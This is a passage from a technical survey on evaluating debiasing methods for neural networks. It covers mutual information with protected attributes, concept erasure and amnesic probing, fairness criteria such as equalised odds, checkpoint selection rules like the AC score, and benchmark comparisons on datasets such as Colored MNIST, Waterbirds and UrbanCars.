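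Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction and true independence together guarantee complete erasure with no unnecessary loss. The proof assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute. If profession is correlated with gender in the data, no method can remove all the information about gender and keep all the information about profession. Simai and colleagues also warn that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee". Saillenfest still calls nonlinear erasure an open challenge.

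A low overall leakage score can also hide leakage within classes. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) trained separate linear probes for each class after erasure and found that low overall leakage did not generally imply low leakage among examples with the same label.

The reverse mismatch, where the outputs are good but the information in the representations is unchanged, occurs in machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of some training data from a trained network. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested networks that had supposedly forgotten one class of CIFAR-10 images. Several no longer classified any images of that class correctly, but a linear probe could still identify the class from their representations. For one method, the probe was right 46.0% of the time, close to its score on a network retrained without the class.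 A probe can therefore normally identify a class to some extent even when the network never learned it, so a fair test needs a retrained network for comparison.

### Whether predictions or content should decide

One position is that accuracy should take precedence, because a classifier affects people through its predictions. If an employer's system treats equally qualified women and men alike, applicants are not affected by whether someone could extract their sex from a hidden layer. Removing the attribute also removes information the task needs when the two are entangled. And erasing sex from Z does not protect privacy if the people who have Z also have the photographs.

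The other position is that features can be reused after the classifier they were trained for is gone. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, describe a producer who supplies representations to many consumers, each with their own task. Because the producer can't test the consumers' future predictions, the paper calls a representation fair only if no downstream model, even a malicious one, could give positive predictions to two groups at rates that differ by more than a chosen limit.

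Under this definition, information about group membership can lead a downstream model to treat the groups differently. If two groups are equally common and the best possible classifier recovers group membership with accuracy q, a downstream model that uses the recovered group as its prediction produces a difference of 2q − 1. For Elazar and Goldberg's accuracy of 56.0%, the difference is 12 points. Li and colleagues could still predict sex from their filtered CelebA photographs 84.74% of the time, so a downstream classifier could treat the sexes 69 points apart.

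Luo and colleagues train an attacker to find the worst case, test it on held-out data, and release the representation only if an upper confidence bound on the difference is small enough. On three datasets, the six other methods they tested either exceeded the limit at least 10% of the time or predicted less well than theirs. But the guarantee assumes the best possible attacker, and in practice they use a trained network instead.

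The right measure depends on how the model will be used. A finished classifier whose features stay private should be judged by its group accuracies, and a high I(Z;A) is no reason to reject it. If other teams will build on the features, or if stored representations might leak without the original images, the information they contain about the protected attribute matters more, and it should be tested with the strongest available attacker. A company that regularly retrains its last layer on new data needs both measures, because group accuracies describe only the current layer, and the next one could use information about the protected attribute that remains in the features.

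Both measures also depend on labelling the right attribute. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the labelled attribute may not be the one the network uses, and that suppressing one shortcut can amplify another.

### Changing the attribute in the input

The most direct test of reliance is to change the attribute, keep everything else the same, and count how many predictions change. This is easy with coloured digits, since experimenters can recolour the same digit in all ten colours. The test can also detect reliance that the accuracy gap misses when opposing effects cancel out.

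Removing the attribute is riskier than swapping it, because the network may treat a missing attribute as one of the attribute's values. Kirichenko and colleagues' images have an easy digit, either a zero or a one, in one half and a harder picture in the other. Blacking out the digit is meant to force the network to use the harder picture, but ones have fewer white pixels than zeros, so the network may treat the empty half as a one. Replacing a zero with an image of a one avoids this problem.

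Even deciding what should stay fixed is hard with faces. An image editor used to change a person's sex may also change hair length, make-up or lighting, and any of these could cause a change in the prediction. The experimenter has to choose whether make-up counts as part of "sex" or part of "everything else". Text has similar problems. Saillenfest notes that targeted edits are hard to automate and often produce awkward sentences, which may affect the network's prediction.

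An experimenter can avoid this problem by making the swap inside the representation. Simai and colleagues' decoder can rebuild a representation with the other gender supplied, and Saillenfest's method maps a representation to its counterpart in another group. The experimenter then runs the original last layer on both versions. However, infinitely many mappings turn the distribution of women's representations into that of men's, and most of them would also change unrelated features of individual people. Saillenfest narrows the choice by assuming that the counterpart lies mainly along the line between the two groups' averages, so the test's accuracy depends on how well that assumption holds.

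### Erasing the attribute from the representation

A related test removes the attribute from Z and checks whether the predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced it for language models. For a binary attribute and a linear last layer, a simple version has four steps:

1. Calculate w, the average Z for women minus the average Z for men, and m, the average Z for everyone.
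2. Remove each person's position along w: Z′ = Z − [w·(Z − m)/(w·w)] w.
3. Feed Z′ to the original last layer, without retraining it.
4. Compare the predictions with the original ones, and with those after removing a random direction.

If the last layer's weights for a score are v, the change in that score is proportional to v·w. In the opening example, on balanced data, w lies entirely in the colour part, where v is zero, so no prediction changes. The test correctly shows no reliance even though I(Z;A) is at its maximum.

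Elazar and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT. A linear probe predicted whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. Erasing this information left BERT's accuracy at predicting words essentially unchanged, at 94.0% before and 94.2% after. Erasing information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 89.7%. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the effect of erasure.

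Their erasure method trained one probe after another and removed every direction the probes found, which could be hundreds. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the test for grammatical relations. The old method reduced word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 8.7%, but removing the same number of random directions reduced it to 4.7%, so the drop was no evidence that BERT used the relations. Removing only differences between averages, as in the steps above, reduced accuracy to 79.5%, while random removals left it at 94.0%. This is good evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations, though far less than the original drop suggested.

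Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran a second check, introduced by Elazar and colleagues. They gave the erased property back to the network as an explicit label and retrained the output layer. Performance recovered to about 97%, so the erasure had done little damage beyond removing that property.

Correlated data can make a network appear to use sex when it doesn't. If most blond people in the data are women, the difference between the average woman and the average man includes some blondness. Erasing that difference also removes information about hair, so even a network that ignores sex will change its predictions. Fitting w on balanced data avoids this.

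Linear erasure can also miss reliance on the protected attribute. In the earlier example, two features have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men. Both groups' averages are zero, so linear erasure removes nothing, but the last layer can still use the features to treat the sexes differently. Nonlinear erasure could detect this reliance, but it changes Z more, so it is harder to rule out damage to other information.

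*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a complementary test, activation patching, which copies part of one example's representation into another's. If giving a woman's representation a man's value along w changes the prediction, that part of Z is enough to influence the output. Patching can create combinations that never occur in real data, so a changed prediction may partly reflect the network's response to an unfamiliar input.

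### Comparing predictions directly

One can also measure the information in the predictions Ŷ instead of in Z. I(Ŷ;A) is zero exactly when every group receives each prediction at the same rate, a fairness criterion called demographic parity. I(Ŷ;A|Y) is zero exactly when this holds among people with the same true label, which is called separation or, for binary classifiers, equalised odds. As Xu points out, the label and the attribute are usually both discrete, so one can calculate I(Ŷ;A|Y) from counts without training a critic.

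Li and colleagues' CelebA baseline, with errors spread evenly over the sexes, would give these counts on the balanced test set:

| | Women called blond | Men called blond |
|---|---|---|
| Blond (180 of each sex) | 177 | 61 |
| Not blond (180 of each sex) | 119 | 3 |

Within each row, knowing the prediction gives 0.28 nats of information about sex, so I(Ŷ;A|Y) is 0.28. Ignoring the true labels, I(Ŷ;A) is 0.23.

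Equalised odds and demographic parity can conflict. A classifier that recognises hair colour perfectly satisfies equalised odds on any data, because its predictions don't vary among people with the same hair colour. But it violates demographic parity on the full CelebA dataset, where blond hair is much more common among women than men. Equalised odds is therefore the better criterion for judging whether a classifier relies on a spurious correlation.

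A classifier that is right about every man and wrong about every woman labels half of each sex blond on the balanced test set, so it satisfies demographic parity and I(Ŷ;A) is 0. Its aligned and bias-conflicting accuracies are both 50%, so there is no gap between them. But I(Ŷ;A|Y) is 0.69 nats, the maximum, and worst-group accuracy is 0%.

On balanced data, a representation Z that contains no information about the protected attribute A guarantees demographic parity, by the data processing inequality, but not equalised odds. Elazar and Goldberg state that both hold if nobody can recover the attribute from Z. However, a Z that records only whether a person is bias-conflicting has zero I(Z;A) and is still enough to build the classifier above, which violates equalised odds. Equalised odds is guaranteed if I(Z;A|Y) is zero.

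Like the accuracy gap, I(Ŷ;A|Y) compares different people, so it can be above zero when the classifier doesn't rely on sex, if photographs of blond men are harder to classify. It can also be zero when the classifier does rely on sex, if changing a person's sex would make the prediction right for some people and wrong for equally many others.

I(Ŷ;A|Y) is not necessarily the best quantity to reduce in training. Seo and colleagues compared penalising it, which acts on the predictions, with penalising I(Z;A|Y), which acts on the features. For hair colour in CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 62.7% with the prediction penalty and 67.4% with the feature penalty. For recognising pale skin, it was 60.8% and 68.7%. The hair-colour difference is within sampling error, but both results favour the feature penalty. This suggests that reducing information about the attribute in the features can be a useful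 training target even when the goal is to debias the predictions.

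## Comparing debiasing methods fairly

In one large comparison, Learning from Failure (LfF) scored 27 points above the baseline on Colored MNIST but 12 points below it on BFFHQ. Which method looks best can also depend on how researchers tune the networks, how strong they make the bias, how many misleading attributes the data contain and how good a baseline they train.

### Choosing settings and checkpoints

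Every debiasing method has settings, such as the weight of a penalty, and training produces a series of saved networks called checkpoints. Researchers usually keep the settings and checkpoint that score best on a validation set held out from the training data. But if the training data are biased, the validation set is too, so a network that relies on the protected attribute will score well on it.

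Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, used a version of Colored MNIST with 0.5% conflicting images. Its validation set has 4,970 aligned images and 30 conflicting ones. Two invented networks show what this does to the choice:

| Network | Aligned | Conflicting | Average over the validation set | AC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies heavily on colour | 100% | 30% | 99.6% | 46% |
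| Mostly reads the digit | 90% | 80% | 89.9% | 85% |

Anyone choosing by average accuracy would keep the first network, though the second is far better on conflicting digits. The last column is the Align-Conflict (AC) score, which Lee and colleagues propose instead. It is the harmonic mean of aligned accuracy a and conflicting accuracy c on the validation set:

AC = 2ac / (a + c).

For the second network, the score is 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 / 1.7 = 0.85. The score equals M − g²/(4M), where M is the ordinary mean of a and c, g is the gap between them, and the second term is a penalty for that gap.

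To test the score, Lee and colleagues trained nine methods (one of them the baseline) and selected networks both ways. These are the average conflicting accuracies on the test sets:

| Test bed | Conflicting share in training | Selected by average accuracy | Selected by AC score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 24.31 | 35.17 |
| Colored MNIST | 20% | 90.40 | 90.46 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 51.12 | 51.30 |
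| BFFHQ | 5% | 76.16 | 79.09 |
| Waterbirds | 0.5% | 33.31 | 52.13 |
| Waterbirds | 20% | 65.13 | 69.93 |

On Waterbirds, the selection rule alone made a 19-point difference, more than many debiasing methods gain. Yet Lee and colleagues found that several well-known papers, including the one that introduced LfF, don't specify which rule they used.

The experiment is good evidence that attribute labels on the validation set are worth having. It is much weaker evidence for the harmonic mean, because it compares the harmonic mean only with average accuracy, which ignores those labels. Worst-group accuracy also uses the labels and might do just as well.

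With ten classes, the AC score can rank two networks in the opposite order from unbiased accuracy. On Colored MNIST, 90% of an unbiased test set is conflicting, but the AC score gives aligned and conflicting accuracy equal weight. A network with 100% aligned and 60% conflicting accuracy has an AC score of 75% and an unbiased accuracy of 64%. A network with 70% on both has an AC score and an unbiased accuracy of 70%.

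The score is also very noisy when conflicting examples are scarce. With 0.5% conflicting images, BFFHQ's validation set has 10 conflicting images and Waterbirds' has 6. A network that is right half the time could easily get anywhere from 2 to 8 out of 10. If someone tried 20 such networks independently, the best would probably get at least 8, and it would be chosen mostly because of luck.

### Attribute labels used only for tuning

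A balanced validation set would avoid some of these problems, but building one requires attribute labels on the pool of examples it comes from and takes rare bias-conflicting examples away from training. The AC score needs attribute labels only on a random validation sample, which is much less work, but a method tuned with this score has still used attribute labels.

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) introduces JTT, a method that trains an ordinary network briefly, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network on data that repeat those examples many times. Neither stage uses attribute labels. But Liu and colleagues choose the number of repeats and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on a small validation set with attribute labels, and they report that those labels were essential.

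*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless lists both JTT and its own method as using no validation labels. On CelebA, JTT has a worst-group accuracy of 81.10%, and the paper's method has 84.27%. If the JTT figure comes from a network tuned in the usual way, the mistake puts the paper's own method at a disadvantage, because JTT was tuned with validation labels and the paper's method was not.

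One way to compare methods evenly is to use attribute labels to select every method's checkpoint. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) does this by choosing checkpoints by worst-group accuracy, even for methods designed to work without attribute labels. This is fair between methods, but it probably overstates how well the label-free ones would perform for a user who has no labels.

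Researchers should tune the baseline the same way they tune the debiasing methods. Kirichenko and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ordinary training is a strong competitor when it is tuned by worst-group accuracy. Liu and colleagues point out that JTT is the same as ordinary training when it includes each misclassified example only once, so with a large enough validation set it should never do worse than the baseline. If a method that includes ordinary training as a special case does much worse than the baseline, poor tuning is a likely cause.

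*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) presents evidence that group labels are unnecessary even for model selection. Its method, EVaLS, infers groups, called environments, and keeps the network whose accuracy in its worst environment is highest. This can only work as well as these environments separate conflicting examples from aligned ones.

### Choosing the network with the least mutual information

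Ragonesi and colleagues propose choosing, among the networks that fit the training data, the one whose representation has the lowest mutual information with the protected attribute. For their method, which uses MINE as a training penalty, this means taking the largest penalty weight λ at which the network still learns its training labels. The rule needs no validation data, but it does require knowing the attribute's value for every training example.

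The main evidence is the coloured-digit experiment, where a larger λ lowered the estimated information and raised test accuracy. The plots cover only three values of λ and two strengths of bias. On credit records from 1,000 customers, with age as the attribute, the penalty brought the two age groups' true positive rates closer together but didn't raise accuracy.

That is weak evidence for a general rule, and results from other methods contradict it. On CelebA, Seo and colleagues' penalty left far less information in the features than Group DRO did, but its worst-group accuracy was lower.

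The floor on mutual information causes another problem. In one face dataset that Ragonesi and colleagues used, every woman was 30 or younger and every man was over 40. Age determines sex in this dataset, so a network that fits the labels perfectly must hold at least H(Y) nats of information about age, even if it never uses age. Among these networks, the rule can only favour those that record age less precisely within each group, which has little to do with how they tell women from men.

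The rule therefore makes most sense for choosing between settings of a single method when the bias is moderate, with a new critic to check the result.

### When the bias is weak

The breaking points that Li and colleagues measured mark where a bias becomes too strong for debiasing to help. There is also a limit at the other end. Lee and colleagues point out that earlier papers rarely tested with more than 5% conflicting examples, so they compared their nine methods on data with between 0.5% and 20%. They selected every network by AC score and averaged over five runs. These are some of the unbiased accuracies:

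| Test bed | Conflicting share | Baseline | LfF | BiasEnsemble | ReBias | SoftCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 34.61 | 62.01 | 66.71 | 21.62 | 31.29 |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 81.56 | 86.43 | 88.74 | 73.24 | 79.46 |
| Colored MNIST | 20% | 92.77 | 90.76 | 91.32 | 91.68 | 89.57 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 73.46 | 73.07 | 69.61 | 76.64 | 76.09 |
| BFFHQ | 5% | 89.42 | 78.55 | 79.80 | 91.91 | 90.65 |
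| BFFHQ | 20% | 95.47 | 83.59 | 89.60 | 96.43 | 95.47 |
| Waterbirds | 0.5% | 64.18 | 59.80 | 61.73 | 66.57 | 77.96 |
| Waterbirds | 5% | 73.24 | 65.84 | 70.84 | 70.95 | 77.97 |
| Waterbirds | 20% | 79.23 | 72.94 | 77.95 | 79.30 | 77.90 |

BiasEnsemble refines LfF by making its biased network more biased. ReBias trains against a network that is limited to small image patches and so captures mostly colour and texture. SoftCon gives more weight to bias-conflicting images, which it finds by comparing the features of a biased network.

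No method scores best in every setting. LfF and BiasEnsemble nearly double the baseline's score on Colored MNIST with 0.5% bias-conflicting images, while ReBias does worst there and best on BFFHQ. With 20% bias-conflicting images, the baseline on Colored MNIST beats all eight debiasing methods. Its half-point lead over the closest, EnD, is within the variation between runs, so the safest conclusion is that debiasing no longer helps at that proportion.

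On BFFHQ with 20% conflicting images, LfF's aligned accuracy works out at 85.8%, against 98.0% for the baseline, and its conflicting accuracy was 81.4%, against 92.9%. The gap between aligned and conflicting accuracy is similar for both networks, at 4.4 points for LfF and 5.1 for the baseline. LfF therefore seems to have made the network worse at judging age while barely changing its reliance on sex.

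The baseline was still biased when 20% of the images were conflicting. Its gap was 5 points on BFFHQ, 7 on Colored MNIST and almost 20 on Waterbirds, so a better method would have had room to improve on it.

SoftCon's scores on Waterbirds are somewhat suspicious. They stay at about 78% whether 0.5% or 20% of the training images are bias-conflicting, and at 0.5% the aligned and conflicting accuracies are both about 78%. Roughly 77% of the birds in the training set are landbirds, so if the test set has a similar mix, a classifier that called every bird a landbird would get nearly the same results. That classifier's AC score would be about 77%, far above the 53% that the baseline's test accuracies imply, so AC selection could favour a useless network here. Worst-group accuracy would reveal the problem, because it would be 0%.

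Small design choices can also change whether a method beats the baseline. On BFFHQ with 1% conflicting images, LfF scored 73.37%, below the baseline's 78.05%. When Lee and colleagues replaced LfF's biased network with a much smaller one, without changing the final classifier's architecture, the score rose to 80.47%.

### How many examples carry the bias

In all of these datasets, every example has an attribute value that points to some class. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that real biases are often different, because most examples may carry no misleading cue at all. They separate the size of a bias from its prevalence. For each attribute value a, the magnitude of the bias is

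KL(P(Y), P(Y|A=a)) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / P(y|a)],

which measures how far the labels of examples with that value depart from the labels overall. The prevalence is the share of examples whose attribute value has a magnitude above some threshold.

In the invented population from the introduction, where 40 of 50 women and 10 of 50 men were blond, the magnitude is 0.22 nats for both sexes. This is above a threshold of 0.1 for everyone, so the prevalence is 1.

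Suppose the task is to recognise a person's sex, half the people are men, and 8% of the photographs contain a skateboard, always with a man. A skateboard is a perfect cue. But 46% of the people without one are men, close to half, so the absence of a skateboard has a magnitude of only 0.004 nats. The prevalence is 0.08. A figure for the whole attribute, such as H(Y|A), would average the strong cue in a few photographs with the very weak cue in the rest.

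Kuang and colleagues use a real version of this example, from the photograph collection COCO, and also get a prevalence of 0.08. For COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for criminal defendants with race as the attribute, they get 0.15. The common benchmarks all have a prevalence of 1. They also prove that two attribute values can both be strongly biased only if the label and the attribute have similar frequencies. Benchmark designers arrange for these frequencies to be similar, but they usually differ in natural data. Kuang and colleagues note an exception in CelebA, where heavy makeup and sex are distributed much as in the benchmarks.

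They then trained networks on versions of Colored MNIST with different kinds of bias and tested them on balanced data:

| Training data | Baseline | LfF | LfF with DiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 94.14 | 70.19 | 93.18 |
| All ten colours match their digit 50% of the time | 91.73 | 69.74 | 91.15 |
| One colour matches its digit 98% of the time | 89.82 | 63.35 | 89.12 |
| All ten colours match their digit 98% of the time | 53.38 | 64.59 | 68.00 |

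LfF helped only in the last row, which resembles the usual benchmarks. Elsewhere it cost more than 20 points. (Kuang and colleagues describe the second row as low in prevalence, but by their formula each colour has a magnitude of 0.37 nats. With the threshold of 0.1 that they use for COCO, its prevalence would be 1. It is better to think of it as a mild bias that affects every image.)

They explain that LfF identifies conflicting images as those its biased network misclassifies. If most images carry no misleading cue, the biased network learns to recognise digits from them and classifies them correctly, so they get little weight in training the second network, even though they would be the most useful to it. DiD, their remedy, cuts each image into patches and shuffles the patches before passing the image to the biased network, so the network can use colours but not shapes.

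DiD recovers nearly all the accuracy that LfF lost on Colored MNIST, but it doesn't beat the baseline in the first three rows. On unbiased Corrupted CIFAR-10, LfF with DiD is still more than 10 points below the baseline, at 57.29% against 67.91%. That is a considerable loss of accuracy for someone who doesn't know whether their data are biased.

Part of the accuracy loss may come from tuning. Kuang and colleagues ran the existing methods with the settings from the original papers, which suited strongly biased data. Lee and colleagues did tune LfF, and it scored only 2 points below the baseline on Colored MNIST with 20% bias-conflicting images. But it scored 12 points below the baseline on BFFHQ, so tuning can't be the whole explanation.

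### Two misleading attributes at once

A debiasing method may also face more than one misleading attribute. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars dataset to test methods under this condition. Both the background and the object beside the car usually match the type of car, so either can serve as a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the training data and fails elsewhere. They found that methods that reduced the use of one shortcut increased the use of the other.

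A conflicting set built for one attribute can miss this. Suppose that 95% of cars have a matching background and 95% have a matching object, independently of each other. A tester who knows only about the backgrounds collects the cars on mismatched ones. The object still matches in 95% of those images, so a classifier that now ignores the background and relies only on the object scores 95% and looks thoroughly debiased. If the tester balanced the objects as well, the score would fall to 50%, but the accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds would be zero, so the gap would not reveal that the classifier relies on the object.

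*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, October 2026) shows the same effect in a real classifier, a linear one trained on CLIP features. The worst accuracy is 68.55% when the test images are grouped by car type and background, and 65.32% when they are grouped by car type and object. Where the background and object cues are both wrong, the worst accuracy is 38.71%.

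Those percentages fit groups of 62 images for each combination of car type, background and object. If the worst figures all belong to the same type of car, the classifier got 61 of 62 images right when only the background was wrong, 57 when only the object was wrong, and 24 when both were. It classified most images correctly when either cue was right, so only the images with both cues wrong showed how much it relied on them together.

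The benchmark therefore separately measures how far accuracy falls when the background is unusual, when the object is unusual and when both are. Testing each shortcut in a separate dataset would miss interactions between them. In *MiMu* (2025), networks trained with backgrounds as the shortcut did worst, those trained with watermarks did better, and those trained with both fell in between. Adding the weaker shortcut apparently made the networks rely less on the stronger one.

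### How good is the baseline?

MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which words like "not" are a misleading cue to whether the sentences contradict each other. *Let Samples Speak* reports that JTT beats the baseline on worst-group accuracy for this dataset, 72.60% to 68.11%, but Kuang and colleagues report that it loses, 73.02% to 76.41%. The two comparisons disagree because the baseline's score differs by 8 points, while JTT's is almost the same in both.

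Researchers can deliberately weaken a baseline to match earlier papers. Ragonesi and colleagues had training sets of 36,003 and 16,799 face photographs. Ordinary training on the full sets gave results well above the published ones, so they used only 2,000 photographs from each set, which brought the baseline close to the published results. This allows comparison with older methods, but the reported gains are over a baseline that more data would have improved without any debiasing.

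Pretrained features set a still higher baseline. On BFFHQ with 0.5% conflicting images, the best of Lee and colleagues' nine methods, all trained from random weights, had an unbiased accuracy of 76.64% and a conflicting accuracy of 54.52%. Mertia and colleagues' linear classifier on CLIP features, with no debiasing, had an overall accuracy of 90.80% and an accuracy of 78.00% in its worst group. The test sets may not be identical, but the difference in accuracy is too large for that to matter much.

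The same paper compares this baseline with methods for debiasing frozen features. PRISM uses a language model to identify attributes that are likely to mislead, given only the class names, and then learns a projection that removes them. RoboShot also gets its attributes from a language model, while FairerCLIP requires the user to name them. The table gives the worst accuracy on UrbanCars where both cues are wrong. The first column uses a linear classifier trained on the features, and the second uses CLIP's own method, which chooses the class whose written description is closest to the image.

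| Method | Linear classifier | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no debiasing | 38.71 | 0.00 |
| PRISM | 3.23 | 1.61 |
| PRISM, told the true attributes | 17.74 | 30.65 |
| RoboShot | 8.06 | 0.00 |
| FairerCLIP | 8.06 | 58.06 |
| Mertia and colleagues' method | 81.18 | 81.18 |

PRISM reduced the number of correct answers from 24 out of 62 to 2. Its overall accuracy also fell by about 20 points, so it lost average performance without gaining robustness. One reason is that the language model couldn't have predicted the second shortcut, which exists only because the designers of UrbanCars pasted objects into the pictures. But even when both shortcuts were named correctly, PRISM scored less than half as high as the baseline. Mertia and colleagues found that the directions for background and object overlap considerably in CLIP's features, with a cosine similarity of 0.58. They suggest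 that removing one direction leaves part of the other behind, and that removing several also removes information about the cars.

In the second column, where classification is by closest description, FairerCLIP reaches 58.06% and another method, SEM, reaches 61.29%, both well above the undebiased linear classifier. Existing methods are therefore not always worse than no debiasing. A method can help with one kind of classifier and hurt with another, so a fair table has to include an undebiased baseline for each.

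Mertia and colleagues' method needs no attribute labels or list of suspected biases. It finds pairs of images from different classes that CLIP places very close together. Of the 986 pairs selected on UrbanCars, 94.8% shared a background or an object type, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. The method then learns a linear transformation of the features that pushes these pairs apart and pulls distant images of the same class together. Overall accuracy rose to 90.59%.

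The gain over CLIP is far larger than the sampling error, which is around 10 points on groups of 62 images, but it shrinks when the starting features are better. With features from DINOv3, a newer image model, an undebiased linear classifier reached 80.65%, and Mertia and colleagues' method raised this to 83.87%, a difference of two images. Changing the pretrained model had almost the same effect as the best debiasing method. The method also has four settings to tune on each dataset. Mertia and colleagues tuned them on a held-out split but don't name the score they used, so it is hard to tell whether they used attribute labels to choose the settings.

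### What a results table should state

Most of this information fits in a few lines. Here is how Lee and colleagues' comparison on BFFHQ would look, with the aligned accuracies and sampling margins calculated from their figures:

| | Baseline | LfF |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting share in training | 20% | 20% |
| Network and starting weights | ResNet-18, random | ResNet-18, random |
| Attribute labels used in training | None | None |
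| Attribute labels used in tuning | 2,000 validation images | 2,000 validation images |
| Rule for choosing settings and checkpoint | Highest AC score | Highest AC score |
| Test images | 1,000 aligned, 1,000 conflicting | 1,000 aligned, 1,000 conflicting |
| Aligned accuracy | 98.0 | 85.8 |
| Conflicting accuracy, with standard deviation over five runs | 92.92 ± 0.83 | 81.36 ± 3.16 |
| 95% sampling margin on conflicting accuracy | ± 1.6 | ± 2.4 |

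A full report would also give the accuracy of every cell, or at least the worst one, and the number of settings the researchers tried for each method, since trying more settings makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. It would compare the methods at several bias strengths, including no bias, because users often don't know how biased their data is. If the images contain other attributes that might mislead the classifier, it would break the results down by those too.

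For each estimate of I(Z;A), the table should list the layer, the critic's design, whether the critic was new, the score on shuffled labels, and the examples used. It should also give the maximum, H(A), and the floor, I(Y;A), for those examples.
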